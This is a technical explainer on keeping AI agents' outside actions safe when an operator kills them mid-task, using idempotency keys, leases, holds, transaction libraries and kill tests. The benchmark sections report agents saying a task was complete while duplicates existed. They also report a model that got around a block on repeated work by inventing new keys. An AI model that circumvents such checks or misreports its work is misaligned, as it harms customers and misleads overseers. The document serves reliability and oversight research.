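An agent platform with one central lease service could fail in the same way. If the service went down, every agent would lose its permissions at about the same time, and all would try to renew when it came back. Random delays between retries would spread out the load, but the deployer also has to decide what should happen when each lease expires.

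If the travel agency's agent runs the booking website's server, the lease should cover the agent's permission to change the server, not the server itself. The website then keeps running with its last settings if the agent is killed, and a person can take over later. The deployer also has to name someone who will maintain and pay for any service that must keep running after the agent is gone. A temporary test server can shut down when its lease ends, because nobody depends on it. Physical processes that must not simply stop need a similar distinction.

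## Idempotent calls: making a repeated request safe

Outbox senders and undo processes may have to repeat a request after a crash. Repeating it is safe only if the request is idempotent, meaning that making it twice has the same effect as making it once. If f is the effect of an idempotent request on a state s, then f(f(s)) = f(s).

"Set booking 512 to cancelled" is idempotent, while "charge this card 700 euros" is not. Jena and Dalal (2025) note in *The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field* that the HTTP methods GET, PUT and DELETE are idempotent, but POST and PATCH, which services use for things like creating a charge or editing a record, are not.

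The definition doesn't cover changes that other people make between the two requests. Suppose an agent sets the price of a tour to 300 euros, a colleague lowers it to 280, and a recovery process then repeats the agent's request. The price goes back to 300 even though the request is idempotent. An idempotency key prevents this too, because the provider recognises the repeat and does not carry it out.

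### How an idempotency key works

The client creates the key and sends it with the request. Jena and Dalal's draft for a common web standard, which ran until April 2026, describes what the provider should do in each case. If the travel agency's charge carries the key `trip-118-charge`, the cases are:

| Request | Provider's response |
|---|---|
| First request, for 700 euros | Charges the card and saves the result under the key |
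| Same key and contents, after the first request has finished | Charges nothing and returns the saved result |
| Same key and contents, while the first request is still running | Returns a conflict error, so the caller can wait and try again |
| Same key, but for 750 euros | Charges nothing and returns an error |
| New key, for 700 euros | Charges the card again |

The provider has to save the key in the same step as the charge. If it took the money and crashed before saving the key, it would treat the retry as a new request and the traveller would pay twice.

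A saved result can also mislead. The payment company Stripe keeps the first result for each key, even a server error, according to Stripe's *Idempotent requests*. Stripe's *Advanced error handling* warns that an operation that returned a server error may still have had effects. Even if Stripe later repairs the operation, a repeat with the same key still returns the old error. Someone who wants to know whether the money moved has to look up the payment.

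Keys also expire. Stripe keeps them for at least 24 hours in its older interface and uses a 30-day window in its newer one. Chargebee, a billing company, uses a 30-minute window, according to its *Idempotent requests*. If an operator kills the agent at 17:00 on Friday and a clerk opens the file at 9:00 on Monday, 64 hours have passed, and resending the charge with its original key could charge the traveller again. Once the window has closed, Stripe advises against retrying with either the old key or a new one until somebody has found out what happened to the first request.

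### What a key does after a hard kill

A key makes it safe for whoever takes over to repeat a request, but not to abandon a half-finished sequence. If the operator kills the agent after `book_hotel`, the agency owes 700 euros for a flight and a room and has collected nothing, even if every call in the trip has a key.

An idempotency key usually leaves R(k) unchanged, because R(k) describes what follows if the agent does nothing more, so there is no repeated request to block. The exception is when the network delivers one request twice. A kill during the charge could then leave zero, one or two charges without the key, which rules out the second charge.

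The clerk who finds a log entry for an attempted charge and no reply can resend the request if the log includes the key and the key is still valid. The payment company either makes the charge now or returns the earlier result, so there is exactly one charge and she has its details. This is ideal if the agency still wants the trip, but otherwise she may have caused a charge that she has to refund. For abandoned work, the payment company should also let her look up a request by its key without carrying it out.

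In *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, Xu (2026) tested this difference with real process crashes, replaying 96 saved model responses through an agent runtime connected to a simulated service. The full version used keys, kept a record of each attempted action and queried the service after a crash. It produced no duplicates in 200 trials with a crash or a repeated request, while each of three simpler versions produced duplicates in 117.

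Xu then switched off only the query made after a crash. There were still no duplicates, but in all 100 trials where the crash came just after the service had acted, the runtime could not tell whether the action had happened. The full version ran at about one-seventh the speed of the simplest one. Xu built both the runtime and the service and ran them on one machine, so the results are weak evidence of how real providers behave. But they support the distinction, because the keys stopped the duplicates and only the query showed whether the action had happened.

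### Why checking first is not enough

Without an idempotency key, a tool can check whether the charge exists and resend the request only if it doesn't. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) proves that this can guarantee exactly one charge only if there is a limit on how long a request can stay in flight.

Suppose the harness sends a charge at 10:00 and gets no answer. In one possible world the request is lost and never takes effect. In another it is only late, and takes effect after a delay δ. The proof compares the two:

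1. Take any procedure that acts only on what it can observe, and suppose that when the request is lost, the procedure always gets the charge made within a time T, say one hour.
2. A lost request never produces a charge, so the procedure must send a second request by 11:00.
3. Now suppose the request is late, with δ longer than T + λ, where λ is the time a new charge takes to appear in the provider's records. If λ is two minutes, δ could be 63 minutes. Until 11:00, every lookup gives the same answer as if the request were lost.
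4. The procedure therefore behaves the same way and sends a second request by 11:00.
5. At 11:03 the first request takes effect as well, and the traveller has paid twice.

A time limit on requests would help, but more careful checking would not, because there is nothing to find before 11:03. If the payment company guarantees that no request takes effect more than Δ after the harness sends it, the clerk can wait for Δ + λ and then trust the lookup. A lease can supply this limit if the provider checks that the lease has not expired when it makes the change. Li notes that few providers document a limit.

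The same problem arises if nobody intends to finish the trip, as with the cancellation that reached the airline before the booking did. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) points out that a lookup can return the correct current state while an older request is still in flight. Before closing the file, a clerk who finds no charge needs either a time limit or a way to tell the provider to refuse any later request with that key.

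Li's second proof shows why keys work. It assumes that the provider carries out at most one request per key and returns the original result for any repeat. The sender resends with the same key until it gets an answer. Every copy of the request has the same key, including late copies and any the network delivers twice, so the provider charges at most once. The sender continues until the provider confirms the charge, which guarantees at least one. The sender doesn't need to know whether the first request was lost or late.

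After a hard kill, the provider still prevents a second charge for as long as it keeps the idempotency key. But the killed agent can't keep resending the request, so something else has to resend it if the charge should happen.

### What LIMBO measured

Li also built LIMBO, a test environment that measures how often agents duplicate actions when a call goes wrong. It simulates six services: social media, billing, support tickets, email, a database and software deployment. An agent gets a task such as billing three customers and notifying the finance team, and LIMBO causes one of twelve kinds of fault in one of the agent's calls. A record the agent can't see lists every effect, so grading doesn't depend on the agent's account of what it did. The full study covered 25,930 episodes with nine models.

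The table gives the main results for six frontier models:

| What happened to the request | What the agent saw | Episodes with a duplicate |
|---|---|---|
| The service carried it out, but the reply was lost | A timeout | 0.5% |
| The service carried it out, then reported an error | A server error | 8% |
| It was still in flight and took effect 90 seconds after the agent sent it | A timeout | 56% |
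| The network delivered it twice | Success | 74% |

These models usually checked before retrying. That works when only the reply is lost, because the agent can see that the request took effect. When the request was still in flight, the agent checked, found nothing, and created a duplicate by retrying, consistent with the proof. Duplicate rates in that case ranged from 25% for GPT-6 Astra to 72% for Grok 4.7. When the network delivered a request twice, the agent saw no error and had no reason to check. Two weaker models did worse on the easy cases, creating duplicates in 18% of episodes after a lost reply and 47% after a misleading error.

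In the in-flight episodes, all 123 agents that waited at least a minute before resending still produced a duplicate. Nearly all were using services whose records update after a delay, and they counted that delay from the error instead of from when the late request would take effect, which they couldn't know.

A lookup that can miss recent changes may be worse than none. Agents duplicated 31% of actions when the records lagged, but only 13% when they had no way to check. When they couldn't check, they usually asked a human operator, who in LIMBO could see what had happened.

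At first, only two of the eleven kinds of non-idempotent action accepted an idempotency key. Li then added a key option to all eleven and reran the tests with four models. The agents attached keys in 98% of the episodes with faults, and the overall duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. For requests in flight it fell from 61% to 9%, and for double deliveries from 74% to 7%.

The remaining in-flight duplicates came from agents that sent the first request without a key or changed the key when they retried. In the tests where every action accepted a key, agents retried late requests with their original keys 432 times, and none of these retries caused a duplicate.

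Li also compared keys with waiting, using random delays between 40 seconds and two hours. A policy that waited an hour before checking avoided errors in 84% of episodes, and episodes averaged 50 simulated minutes. When the software around the agent attached keys automatically, 94% of episodes avoided errors and the average fell to 1.5 minutes.

LIMBO did not kill any agents, so it measures the choice a successor would face, not the state a kill leaves. A successor may well do worse, since it usually knows less about the first attempt. The instructions also told agents to perform every action exactly once. When Li removed that sentence, the duplicate rate for requests in flight rose from 58% to 71% across six models.

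The agents' reports were unreliable. In 90% of episodes with a duplicate, the agent reported that it had completed the task. A clerk looking for duplicates after a kill should therefore check the providers' records.

### Wrappers that check before retrying

Some designers build the check into the harness instead of leaving it to the model. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) puts a wrapper around each tool. After an unclear result, the wrapper waits briefly, then checks whether the intended change is present. It retries with the same key only if the change is missing. If the check is inconclusive, it checks again later.

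The wrapper was tested in a simulation on two short office tasks, with 25 runs for each setting. At the highest fault level, agents that retried without checking produced duplicates in 72% of runs on one task and 76% on the other. The wrapper cut both figures to 20%. In a separate test on one task, a version that checked but never retried did at least as well as the full wrapper, with duplicates in about 20% of runs compared with 28%. That is mildly encouraging for hard kills, where a clerk may only want to check.

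The wrapper builds each key from the agent's identity, the type of action, its contents and a rounded time. This works while the wrapper is running. If a different agent takes over an hour later and recalculates the key, the identity and time will have changed, so the key won't match. The harness should therefore save the key when it first sends the request.

Li tried the same kind of wrapper in LIMBO, but it made little difference to the frontier models, which already checked. A fuller version also attached keys where the service accepted them and reported unknown outcomes to the model. With this version, the duplicate rate of the weakest of the four models fell from 40% to 23%. But for GPT-6 Sol, duplicates from requests in flight rose from 50% to 71%. The wrapper's message stated that it would check before any retry, and the model then asked a human for help less often, even though the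 check could not detect a request in flight.

Liu, Liu and Lu (2026), in *RetryBench*, looked at whether a retry is justified, since an unjustified one can succeed by luck. They accept two grounds. Either the provider guarantees that the original key will block a second effect, or there is proof that the first attempt ended without an effect and cannot take effect later. After a lookup that finds nothing, the number of effects depends on both the choice and the hidden truth:

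| Choice | First attempt failed for good | First attempt still in flight | First attempt done but not yet visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat with the original key | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Repeat with a different key | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Do nothing more | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The last row also describes a hard kill that nobody follows up. The deployer has to accept that the call may have either no effect or one effect, but does not have to accept two.

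Liu and colleagues gave three GPT-5.6 models, all with reasoning switched off, the original key and a clear explanation of these rules. Some versions of the prompt also included a second key that would not prevent a duplicate. GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra always used the original. Luna used the original in 39 of 40 decisions when the second key was labeled "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when it was labeled "Candidate recovery key". The test covered four software tasks, so it is weak evidence of how common this mistake is. But a killed agent's log could easily contain several keys, and the agent that takes over should not have to guess which key belongs to which request.

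### When the agent's own code fails

LIMBO and RetryBench create their faults artificially. *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) studies failures that arose naturally in recorded runs of AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps that agents control by writing Python code. One block of code might add a product to a cart, create an address and place an order. If the order fails, the first two changes remain. The agent sees the error, rewrites the block and runs it again.

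The researchers sampled 200 of 1,917 such failures and replayed them, saving the apps' databases before the failed block, after it and at the end of the run. The databases showed that 145 blocks had taken partial effect, and the researchers could determine the outcome in 143. In 30 of those 143, the agent's recovery did something harmful that the task did not allow. After adjusting for how they drew the sample, they estimate the rate of harmful recovery at 24.6% (95% interval 15.6% to 34.4%).

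Of the 30 harmful recoveries, 20 duplicated an earlier effect, 4 deleted something that was there before, and 6 made a new mistake, such as ordering the wrong product. In every case, the harm remained when the run ended. Most of the models were old, and one setup of the small model gpt-oss-20b accounted for 77 of the 143 cases, so the rate may not hold for current agents.

Trofimov and Novikov then tested keys in a pilot with 17 of these cases. They replayed each case up to the failure and had gpt-oss-20b continue from there. Six continuations were harmful without keys. Five were harmful when the model had to supply a key for each operation and the software blocked repeats of the same key. Seven were harmful when the software also rejected calls that bypassed the key check. These differences are too small to show any effect. The main problem was that the model gave the same operation a new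 key when it rewrote its code. In another version, the researchers set the keys for the earlier calls themselves. The software flagged three repeats of finished work, and each time the model got around the block by using a new key.

This looks like the opposite of LIMBO's result, but the two studies tested different things:

| | LIMBO | AppWorld study |
|---|---|---|
| Failure | A fault added to one call | An error in the agent's own code, after some calls had worked |
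| What the agent has to redo | One call | A block of several calls, which it rewrites |
| Models tested with keys | Four, three of them frontier models | One small model |
| Harm counted | Duplicates | Duplicates, deletions and wrong changes |
| Result with keys | Duplicates fell from 28% to 4% | No detectable change in 17 cases |

The results are compatible, because a key works only if it stays the same when the call is repeated. LIMBO's agents usually kept their keys, while the model in the pilot did not. A key also cannot stop an agent from ordering the wrong product for the first time, and a third of the harmful recoveries in AppWorld involved no duplicate. A hard kill is more like the AppWorld case, since several calls may have succeeded and a successor has to write the rest of the work again. But the pilot is too small, and its model too weak, to predict how a stronger successor would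 behave.

### Why a restarted model changes the key

After a restart, an ordinary program can run the same code and send the same request, but a language model writes its request again and may word it differently or choose a new reference number. This can happen even at temperature 0, the setting that makes a model's output most repeatable, because small rounding differences in the hardware can change the text. If the operator restores the agent from a checkpoint saved before the first request, the model also has no record of the key it used.

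*ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with an agent running Qwen3-32B. In all ten trials that restored the agent to a point before a completed action, the agent repeated the action and the service accepted it as new. Ten trials without a restore produced no duplicates. Trofimov and Novikov also cite *Rubicon*, a study of simulated crashes in which the key changed in 29 of 66 recoveries.

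The harness should therefore assign the key. It can do so in four steps:

1. Before the first attempt, the harness gives the intended effect a key, such as `trip-118-charge`.
2. It saves the key and the complete request outside the agent.
3. It sends the request with that key, replacing any key the model supplies.
4. After a kill, whoever takes over resends the saved request and does not ask a model to write a new one.

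If the kill falls between the second and third steps, the record describes a request that the provider never received. The successor can't tell whether the request arrived, but can safely resend it while the key is valid. Stripe's development kits can generate keys for their own automatic retries. For retries after a process restarts, Stripe tells developers to create and save the key themselves.

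The key must also identify the action itself, whichever step it falls in. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) gives the example key `run-42/step-9`, which a second attempt at step nine must reuse. This works if the steps are fixed, but a restarted model might make a new plan in which the charge is step eight, and the new key would then allow a second charge. Stripe suggests basing the key on something like a shopping cart's ID. For the trip, the key could identify "the payment for trip 118", which stays the same however the model arranges its steps.

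A key based only on a call's contents is simpler but less reliable. Trofimov and Novikov calculated that such keys would have caught every harmful action in 14 to 18 of the 30 harmful recoveries. They would also have matched legitimate actions in 30 cases, for example when an agent emptied a cart and then needed to add the same product again. A travel agency could have the same problem if a customer wants two identical tickets. The harness has to give the second purchase its own key, and it may need a person to confirm that the purchase isn't a mistake.

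An idempotency key identifies an operation but does not show whether the sender is still allowed to perform it. If an operator kills the agent while its first charge request is in flight, the request arrives with a valid, unused key, and the payment company will carry it out. To prevent the charge, the request must rely on a permission that has expired by the time it arrives, or carry a fencing token that the payment company now rejects.

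## A full example: several safeguards together, killed at each step

An idempotency key prevents a second charge, a deadline prevents a late one, and a refund returns money already paid. Each safeguard handles a kill at a different moment, so the travel agency needs several to protect the whole trip.

### The trip with safeguards

The safeguarded version divides the work between two programs. The agent gathers what the trip needs but buys nothing. A settlement program, which is ordinary code without a language model, then makes the purchases from another machine under its own login. The airline and the hotel each offer holds that lapse after 20 minutes. The payment company lets the agency attach a key and a deadline to each charge and look up a charge by its key. The agent starts at 10:00.

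1. The harness opens a record for trip 118 in the agency's database, with a deadline of 10:10 and a key for every later request.
2. The agent holds a 400-euro seat. The airline puts it back on sale at 10:21 unless the agency buys it first.
3. The agent holds a 300-euro room, which the hotel releases at 10:22.
4. The agent writes the confirmation email. The tool saves it in the outbox as a draft attached to trip 118.
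5. The harness adds a refund instruction to the record: unless the trip commits, return whatever the payment company charged under `trip-118-charge`.
6. The harness sends the 700-euro charge under that key. The payment company refuses the request if it has not carried it out by 10:10.
7. The agent marks the trip "ready", which ends its part of the work.
8. The settlement program checks with the three providers that the charge and both holds exist, then changes the record to "committed".
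9. It buys the room and then the seat, each under its own key.
10. It sends the email.
11. It records that the email has gone and closes the trip.

If the trip is not "ready" by 10:10, the settlement program changes the record to "cancelled", and the database then refuses a late "ready" from a slow agent. The program waits until 10:12 to give any charge time to appear in the payment company's records. It then looks for a charge, refunds it if there is one, and deletes the draft. It doesn't need to release the holds, because they expire on their own.

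The room comes before the seat in step 9 because the agency can cancel the room for free if the airline then refuses to sell. The charge comes before both purchases, so the agency never owes money that it hasn't collected. That order moves the risk to the traveller, who may have to wait for a refund. An agency that would rather carry the risk itself could charge the card after buying.

The settlement program's login should also restrict it to refunding charges listed in the trip record. Trofimov and Novikov advise limiting what a recovery may write, because a list of what the failed code did doesn't authorize new actions.

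*Tracking State Footprints* (2026) proposes giving such a record to a fresh agent, which would try to recover from the partial effects. That could suit an unusual job that somebody still wants done. Here the agency has made every decision in advance, so ordinary code can carry them out without the risk of a second model making new mistakes.

### Killing the agent

The table assumes that the operator kills the agent and nobody restarts it.

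| Last event before the kill | What exists | What lapses by itself | What the settlement program must do | Harm that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Record opened | An empty trip record | Nothing | Cancel the record | None |
| 2. Seat held | A held seat | The hold | Cancel the record | The airline can't sell one seat for up to 20 minutes |
| 3. Room held | A held seat and room | Both holds | Cancel the record | The same, and one room is off sale |
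| 4. Email drafted | The same, and a draft | Both holds | Cancel the record and delete the draft | The same |
| 5. Refund recorded | The same, and a refund instruction | Both holds | The same, after looking for a charge and finding none | The same |
| 6a. Charge sent, no reply yet | The same, and perhaps a charge | Both holds, and the charge request at 10:10 | Look up the charge at 10:12 and refund it if it exists | The traveller may be without 700 euros until the refund arrives |
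| 6b. Charge confirmed | The same, and a charge | Both holds | Refund the charge | The traveller is without 700 euros until the refund arrives |
| 7. Trip marked "ready" | Everything the trip needs | Nothing, if the purchases follow in time | Continue from step 8 | None from the kill |

A kill while a hold request is in flight has the outcome shown in one of two neighbouring rows. If the request arrives late, that delays the end of the hold but doesn't prevent it.

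With the unprotected tools, a kill after the second call left the agency owing 700 euros for a trip that nobody had paid for. With the safeguards, the worst result is a refund, and only a kill between steps 6 and 7 causes it. If the agent's run takes five minutes and the time between those steps is five seconds, a kill at a random moment has a 1 in 60 chance of causing a refund. The real chance could be higher, because an operator who sees an unexpected charge may kill the agent.

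The agency has to decide how to handle the last row, because the settlement program could buy the room a second after an operator kills the agent for choosing the wrong hotel. The operator can prevent the purchase by changing the record to "cancelled" at any time before the commit. To leave time for that, the agency could require a clerk's approval at step 8, but the clerk would have to answer before the holds lapse.

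These safeguards depend on what the providers offer. If the airline only sells seats outright, the 400-euro debt returns at step 2. If the payment company ignores the deadline, a charge can arrive after the settlement program has looked for it and closed the file.

### Killing the settlement program

A power cut or a fault can also stop the settlement program. Unlike the agent, this program should restart, because it carries out decisions that the agency has already approved.

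| Last event before it stopped | What exists | What it does after a restart | Harm that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8. Trip committed | A charge and two holds | Buys the room and seat, or refunds the traveller if a hold has lapsed | Possibly no trip and a wait for the refund |
| 9a. Room bought | A charge, a room and a held seat | Buys the seat, or cancels the room and refunds the traveller if the seat has gone | The same |
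| 9b. Seat bought | A complete trip and an unsent email | Sends the email | The email is late |
| 10. Email sent | A complete trip and a record that lists the email as unsent | Sends the email again or asks a clerk | A duplicate email, or a delay while the clerk checks |

The keys make it safe to repeat a purchase if the program stopped before it saw the reply. Suppose the airline sold the seat at 10:14 and the program restarts at 10:40. If the program repeats the request with the original key, the airline returns the 10:14 sale. A request with a new key would fail because the hold is gone, and the program might then cancel the traveller's room even though they have a flight.

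The worst outcome in this design occurs if nobody restarts the program. The holds expire but the charge stands, so the traveller has paid for nothing. To guard against this, the agency can run a second copy on another machine and alert a clerk when a trip stays open past its deadline. Two copies can safely run at once as long as both use the saved keys and the database lets only one of them change a record from "ready" to "committed".

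### The gap around the email

The last row of the second table describes a gap that reordering the steps cannot close. The program sends the email through a mail provider and records that it was sent in the agency's database. In either order, a kill can happen between the two steps.

As with any outbox, if the program sends the email before recording it as sent, a kill between the two steps can lead to a duplicate after a restart. If it records first, a kill in between leaves the email unsent but listed as sent in the database, and the traveller never receives it. The program can also write "sending" before the send and "sent" afterwards. A record that still says "sending" after a restart shows that the kill came between the two writes, but not whether the email was sent.

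Whether the kill comes just before the email is sent or just after, the disk is the same, because the program writes nothing to it in between. The restarted program therefore does the same thing in both cases. If it resends, a kill after sending results in two emails, and if it doesn't, a kill before sending results in none.

Fault-tolerance researchers call this the output commit problem, a term that dates back to Strom and Yemini's work in 1985. After a crash, a system can restore its own state but not the outside world, so it has to save enough information to account for a message before sending it. Zheng and colleagues see the same problem in agents that restart from a checkpoint.

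The deployer can decide in advance which error to prefer. Let p be the chance that the message had already gone, d the cost of a duplicate and m the cost of a missing message. Resending is better when p·d < (1 − p)·m, or p < m/(m + d). If a second confirmation email costs the agency 1 euro in annoyance and a missing one costs 50, the agency should resend unless it is more than 98% sure that the first one left. For a 700-euro bank transfer without a key, where a delay costs 10 euros, it should resend only if p is below 1.4%, which is so low that a person should check the transfer instead. For the email, the agency can also reduce d by putting the trip number in the subject line, so that a traveller who gets two copies doesn't think there are two trips.

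A mail provider that accepts idempotency keys would let the program resend safely, but the same gap would exist between the provider and the traveller's mail server. The provider's reply may also mean only that the email is queued. *Tracking State Footprints* argues that outside services should confirm when an effect is durable and visible, not just that they have accepted the request.

*Rubicon*, the crash study in which models often changed their keys, treats duplicated effects as an output commit problem, according to Trofimov and Novikov. In its 30 live runs, agents' reports of completed work did not reveal duplicated effects. The scoring program of τ²-bench, a test of customer-service agents, also accepted a refund that the agent had issued twice. A test of the trip protocol should therefore count emails and payments at the providers.

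### Atomix: settling a group of effects together

Atomix, a library by Mohammadi and colleagues, groups several tool calls into one transaction and determines later whether their effects become final. In their main example, the transaction includes a flight, a hotel, a rental car and a confirmation email. The agent receives real confirmations for the three reservations, while Atomix holds back the email.

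While the transaction is open, Atomix records what the agent has read and what it has changed or wants to change. Once no calls are outstanding, the software around the agent seals the transaction. If another read or effect arrives after that, Atomix aborts the transaction. Without the seal, Atomix could release the email while the agent was still adding a fourth reservation.

The transaction may then have to wait for other agents. Suppose one agent is cancelling booking 512 while another is changing its date. Atomix numbers their work 5 and 6. It also keeps a counter for each resource, called a frontier, which may reach 6 only when all work on that booking with a lower number has finished. A transaction T commits only if

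frontier(r) ≥ e(T) for every resource r that it read or changed,

where e(T) is the highest number among its reads and effects. The date change therefore waits for the cancellation. If the cancellation goes through, the booking has a new version, and Atomix aborts the date change because the agent planned it from old information.

When the transaction commits, Atomix accepts the reservations as final and releases everything it has held back. If the transaction aborts, Atomix cancels the reservations in reverse order and discards what it held back.

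Atomix would still need the expiring holds from the trip protocol, because the cancellation code stops running when the agent is killed. A killed agent can also keep a frontier from advancing, which blocks other agents' work on the same booking until the software around the agent times out.

When a transaction contains two irreversible effects, such as a bank transfer and an email, Atomix releases them one after the other at commit, so the first can go out without the second. If the second keeps failing, Atomix stops and records which one went out. Mohammadi and colleagues explain that no software above the tools can prevent this, because both services would need to share a commit procedure.

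They tested recovery on retail tasks from τ-bench, an earlier version of the same customer-service test, using GPT-4.1. In the hardest setting each tool call had a 30% chance of a fault. A second test tried to make each mechanism send an email that it should have held back. The table shows Atomix and four of the alternatives:

| Mechanism | Tasks finished cleanly at a 30% fault rate | Invalid emails sent, out of 500 |
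|---|---|---|
| Atomix | 57% | 0 |
| Checkpoint replay: restore the agent and run again | 53% | 200 |
| Saga: run compensations after a failure | 7% | 400 |
| Try-confirm-cancel: reserve first, then confirm | 3% | 0 |
| No protection | 0% | 500 |

Six of the seven alternatives in the first test finished between 0% and 7% of tasks cleanly. Even without faults, Atomix finished only 60%, so the faults lowered its completion rate only slightly. But each figure at the 30% fault rate comes from 30 tasks, and Atomix and checkpoint replay differ by one task. Atomix's lead also depends on the pattern of faults. When faults came in bursts of three, at an overall rate of about 12%, it finished 67% of tasks, compared with 60% for an unprotected agent.

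The email test gives a clearer reason to prefer Atomix to checkpoint replay. It used a real mail and web endpoint, with 100 trials for each of five reasons for aborting, such as a failed tool or a timeout. Atomix delivered all 500 emails that it should have sent. When the researchers deliberately gave the email the wrong class, 300 of the 500 invalid messages went out, so the protection depends on labeling the tool correctly.

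Mohammadi and colleagues do not claim full crash safety. Their evidence on crashes comes from unit tests, which check a small piece of the program in isolation. They ran 50 trials at each of four crash points around a single effect, and none produced a duplicate. In all 100 trials where the crash came before the effect, the effect never happened. The researchers count these effects as lost, but that is the right outcome for somebody who has killed an agent on purpose.

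### Cordon: checking the whole task before anything leaves

Atomix leaves it to an optional check, supplied by the deployer, to decide whether a transaction makes sense. That check is the centre of *Cordon*, which handles a task in three phases:

1. In the prepare phase, the agent works on a shadow copy of its files, and outgoing messages wait in an outbox.
2. In the validate phase, Cordon examines the staged changes, the waiting messages, the agent's permissions and the path by which information reached each message.
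3. In the last phase, it either commits the changes and releases the approved messages, or aborts and discards both.

In the paper's example, an agent investigates a service failure. It reads a log that contains a secret key, summarises the log and prepares a chat message from the summary. Each call looks harmless on its own. Cordon has recorded that the message derives from the log, so it can stop the message even if the key no longer appears in its original form.

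For hard kills, the recovery rules are more useful than the checks. Cordon keeps its records in a local service separate from the agent software. Before a commit, the service saves a list of everything it is about to change or send. After a crash, the next action depends on the last state on disk:

| State on disk | What Cordon does |
|---|---|
| Prepared, with no sign that a command ran | Aborts |
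| Some commands ran | Asks a person, because it can't tell how far they got |
| Validation under way | Validates again |
| Validated, with the commit under way | Finishes if the files still match the saved list, otherwise rolls back |
| A message is waiting | Leaves it waiting |
| A message may have gone | Does not resend it without evidence that the first attempt failed |

The last rule is the opposite of the travel agency's email rule. It suits a general system, where a duplicate could be a nuisance or a second payment and there is no way to tell which. The agency knows what its email contains, so it can choose to resend.

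Cordon's developers tested it on 45 workflows that each ended in a harmful action, such as leaking a secret or deleting many files. An unprotected agent completed the harmful action in all 45. Stand-ins for existing defences stopped 14 of the actions before they happened and detected 5 afterwards. Cordon stopped all 45. The developers built the workflows around five kinds of risk that Cordon's rules address, so the result shows that the rules work as intended but gives little idea of how many unfamiliar risks they would catch.

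In a second test, scripts without a language model made a bad change, rolled it back and checked whether work could continue. Cordon passed all 15 trials, with a median rollback time of about 4 milliseconds. Git's ordinary restore command passed none, because it left behind files that git wasn't tracking. Adding a clean-up command raised that to 12, and the remaining failures came from file permissions that git doesn't restore. Nothing killed Cordon or the agent in these trials, so they tested rollback but not the recovery rules in the table.

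### Agentic Transaction: committing only what passes a check

Reliable database transactions have four properties, known as ACID. A transaction takes effect completely or not at all (atomicity), follows the database's rules (consistency), does not interfere with others running at the same time (isolation) and survives a crash once committed (durability). *Agentic Transaction* (Sun, Wang and Li, 2026) adapts all four to agents.

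Their agent analyses data in cycles. In each cycle, it explores the files, runs code and validates the result. If validation succeeds, the agent adds the cycle's output to a workspace that only grows. Otherwise it discards the attempt and retries up to twice. A killed agent would leave the results of its finished cycles and perhaps an unfinished attempt. These leftovers are harmless as long as nobody uses an incomplete analysis.

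The validation partly uses a small language model to measure how much more probable a decision in the code becomes when the model is also given the evidence from the exploration. A small increase suggests that the evidence doesn't support the decision, so the agent retries. This is a reasonable filter for an analysis that somebody will read later, but it would be a poor substitute for the check in step 8 of the trip, where the settlement program can check with the payment company whether the charge exists.

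On KramaBench, a set of 104 data-analysis tasks, the system scored 74.6 with the model Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, compared with 64.0 for Claude Code with the same model. In one of the six subject areas, the score fell from 90.0 to 78.3 when failed attempts could change the workspace and the agent's memory. Keeping failed work separate therefore seems to help when an agent keeps running, as well as protecting against harm when it stops. Sun and colleagues include outside actions in their definition and would roll them back or compensate for them, but their experiments involve only data files and no kills.

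### What the experiments actually stopped

Many papers on this subject report recovery from "failures", and the word covers very different events:

| Study | What the researchers made fail | Did a whole process die? | Effects at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mohammadi and colleagues, main tests | Single tool calls | No | Simulated shop orders, real test emails |
| *Cordon* | Scripted steps | No | Local files |
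| Sun and colleagues | Nothing | No | Data files |
| Shi | An index server, at five points | Yes | The server's own index |
| Xu | An agent runtime replaying saved model responses | Yes | Records in a simulated service |
| Deochake | The parent of a group of live subagents | Yes | Further tool calls by the subagents |
| Zhang | Worker processes, at six points | Yes | Entries in a separate provider's ledger |

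The harness can still run its undo code after a failed call, so the results in the first two rows provide little evidence about hard kills.

Zhang's test of Agent libOS is the closest match to the trip example. The software records each request before sending it to a provider and records the outcome afterwards. If it crashes in between, it marks the outcome "unknown" and does not repeat the request. The test crashed separate worker processes while an independent ledger recorded what the provider had done. To pass, the software had to contact the provider at most once across the crash and restart, recognise any receipt the provider issued, and leave unknown cases for a person. It passed all six cases, which is good evidence for the rule against blind repeats, but six cases are too few to show how often it might fail.

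In these tests the researchers mostly restarted the killed program and checked that it recovered. Deochake's test is the exception, but it measured how long access lasted, not what happened afterwards to the effects of the agent's earlier actions. Ding and colleagues found a similar gap in their survey of 435 works. Only 27 offered any rollback, and none scored the rollback of tool effects after the agent's authority had lapsed.

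### A test that would settle the matter

The missing experiment would kill the agent at every step, not restart it, and then check whether the outside world is in one of the states the deployer has accepted. The trip protocol shows what this would involve.

The agent, the settlement program and the three providers would run as separate processes, and each provider would keep its own ledger. The test would send SIGKILL to the agent at a chosen point, then let the settlement program and the timers run until the last hold has lapsed and the last refund has gone through. It would then read the ledgers and pass if every charge without a trip has a refund, no hold remains and no email describes a booking that doesn't exist. A simulated clock would let each run skip the waiting.

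*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends killing the process at five points for each outside effect, from before the work starts until its completion is recorded. The most important point is after the outside call has returned but before the program has recorded it. The test must check the exit status to confirm that the kill ended the process, because a badly timed kill may hit a safe moment but be reported as hitting a dangerous one. Shi solved the timing problem by having the process pause at the chosen point and signal that it was ready before the test killed it.

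The same sweep should also run on a naive version that repeats its work after a restart. That version should create duplicates whenever it is killed after the provider has acted. If it doesn't, the test is either missing those kill points or blocking the effects it should count. For the trip, the unprotected tools would be a second control, since they should leave behind seats and rooms that nobody has paid for.

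The recovery software needs the same testing. The test should kill the settlement program at each of its steps, and then kill both programs together, as a power cut would. During the test, providers should sometimes delay a request past its deadline or deliver it twice.

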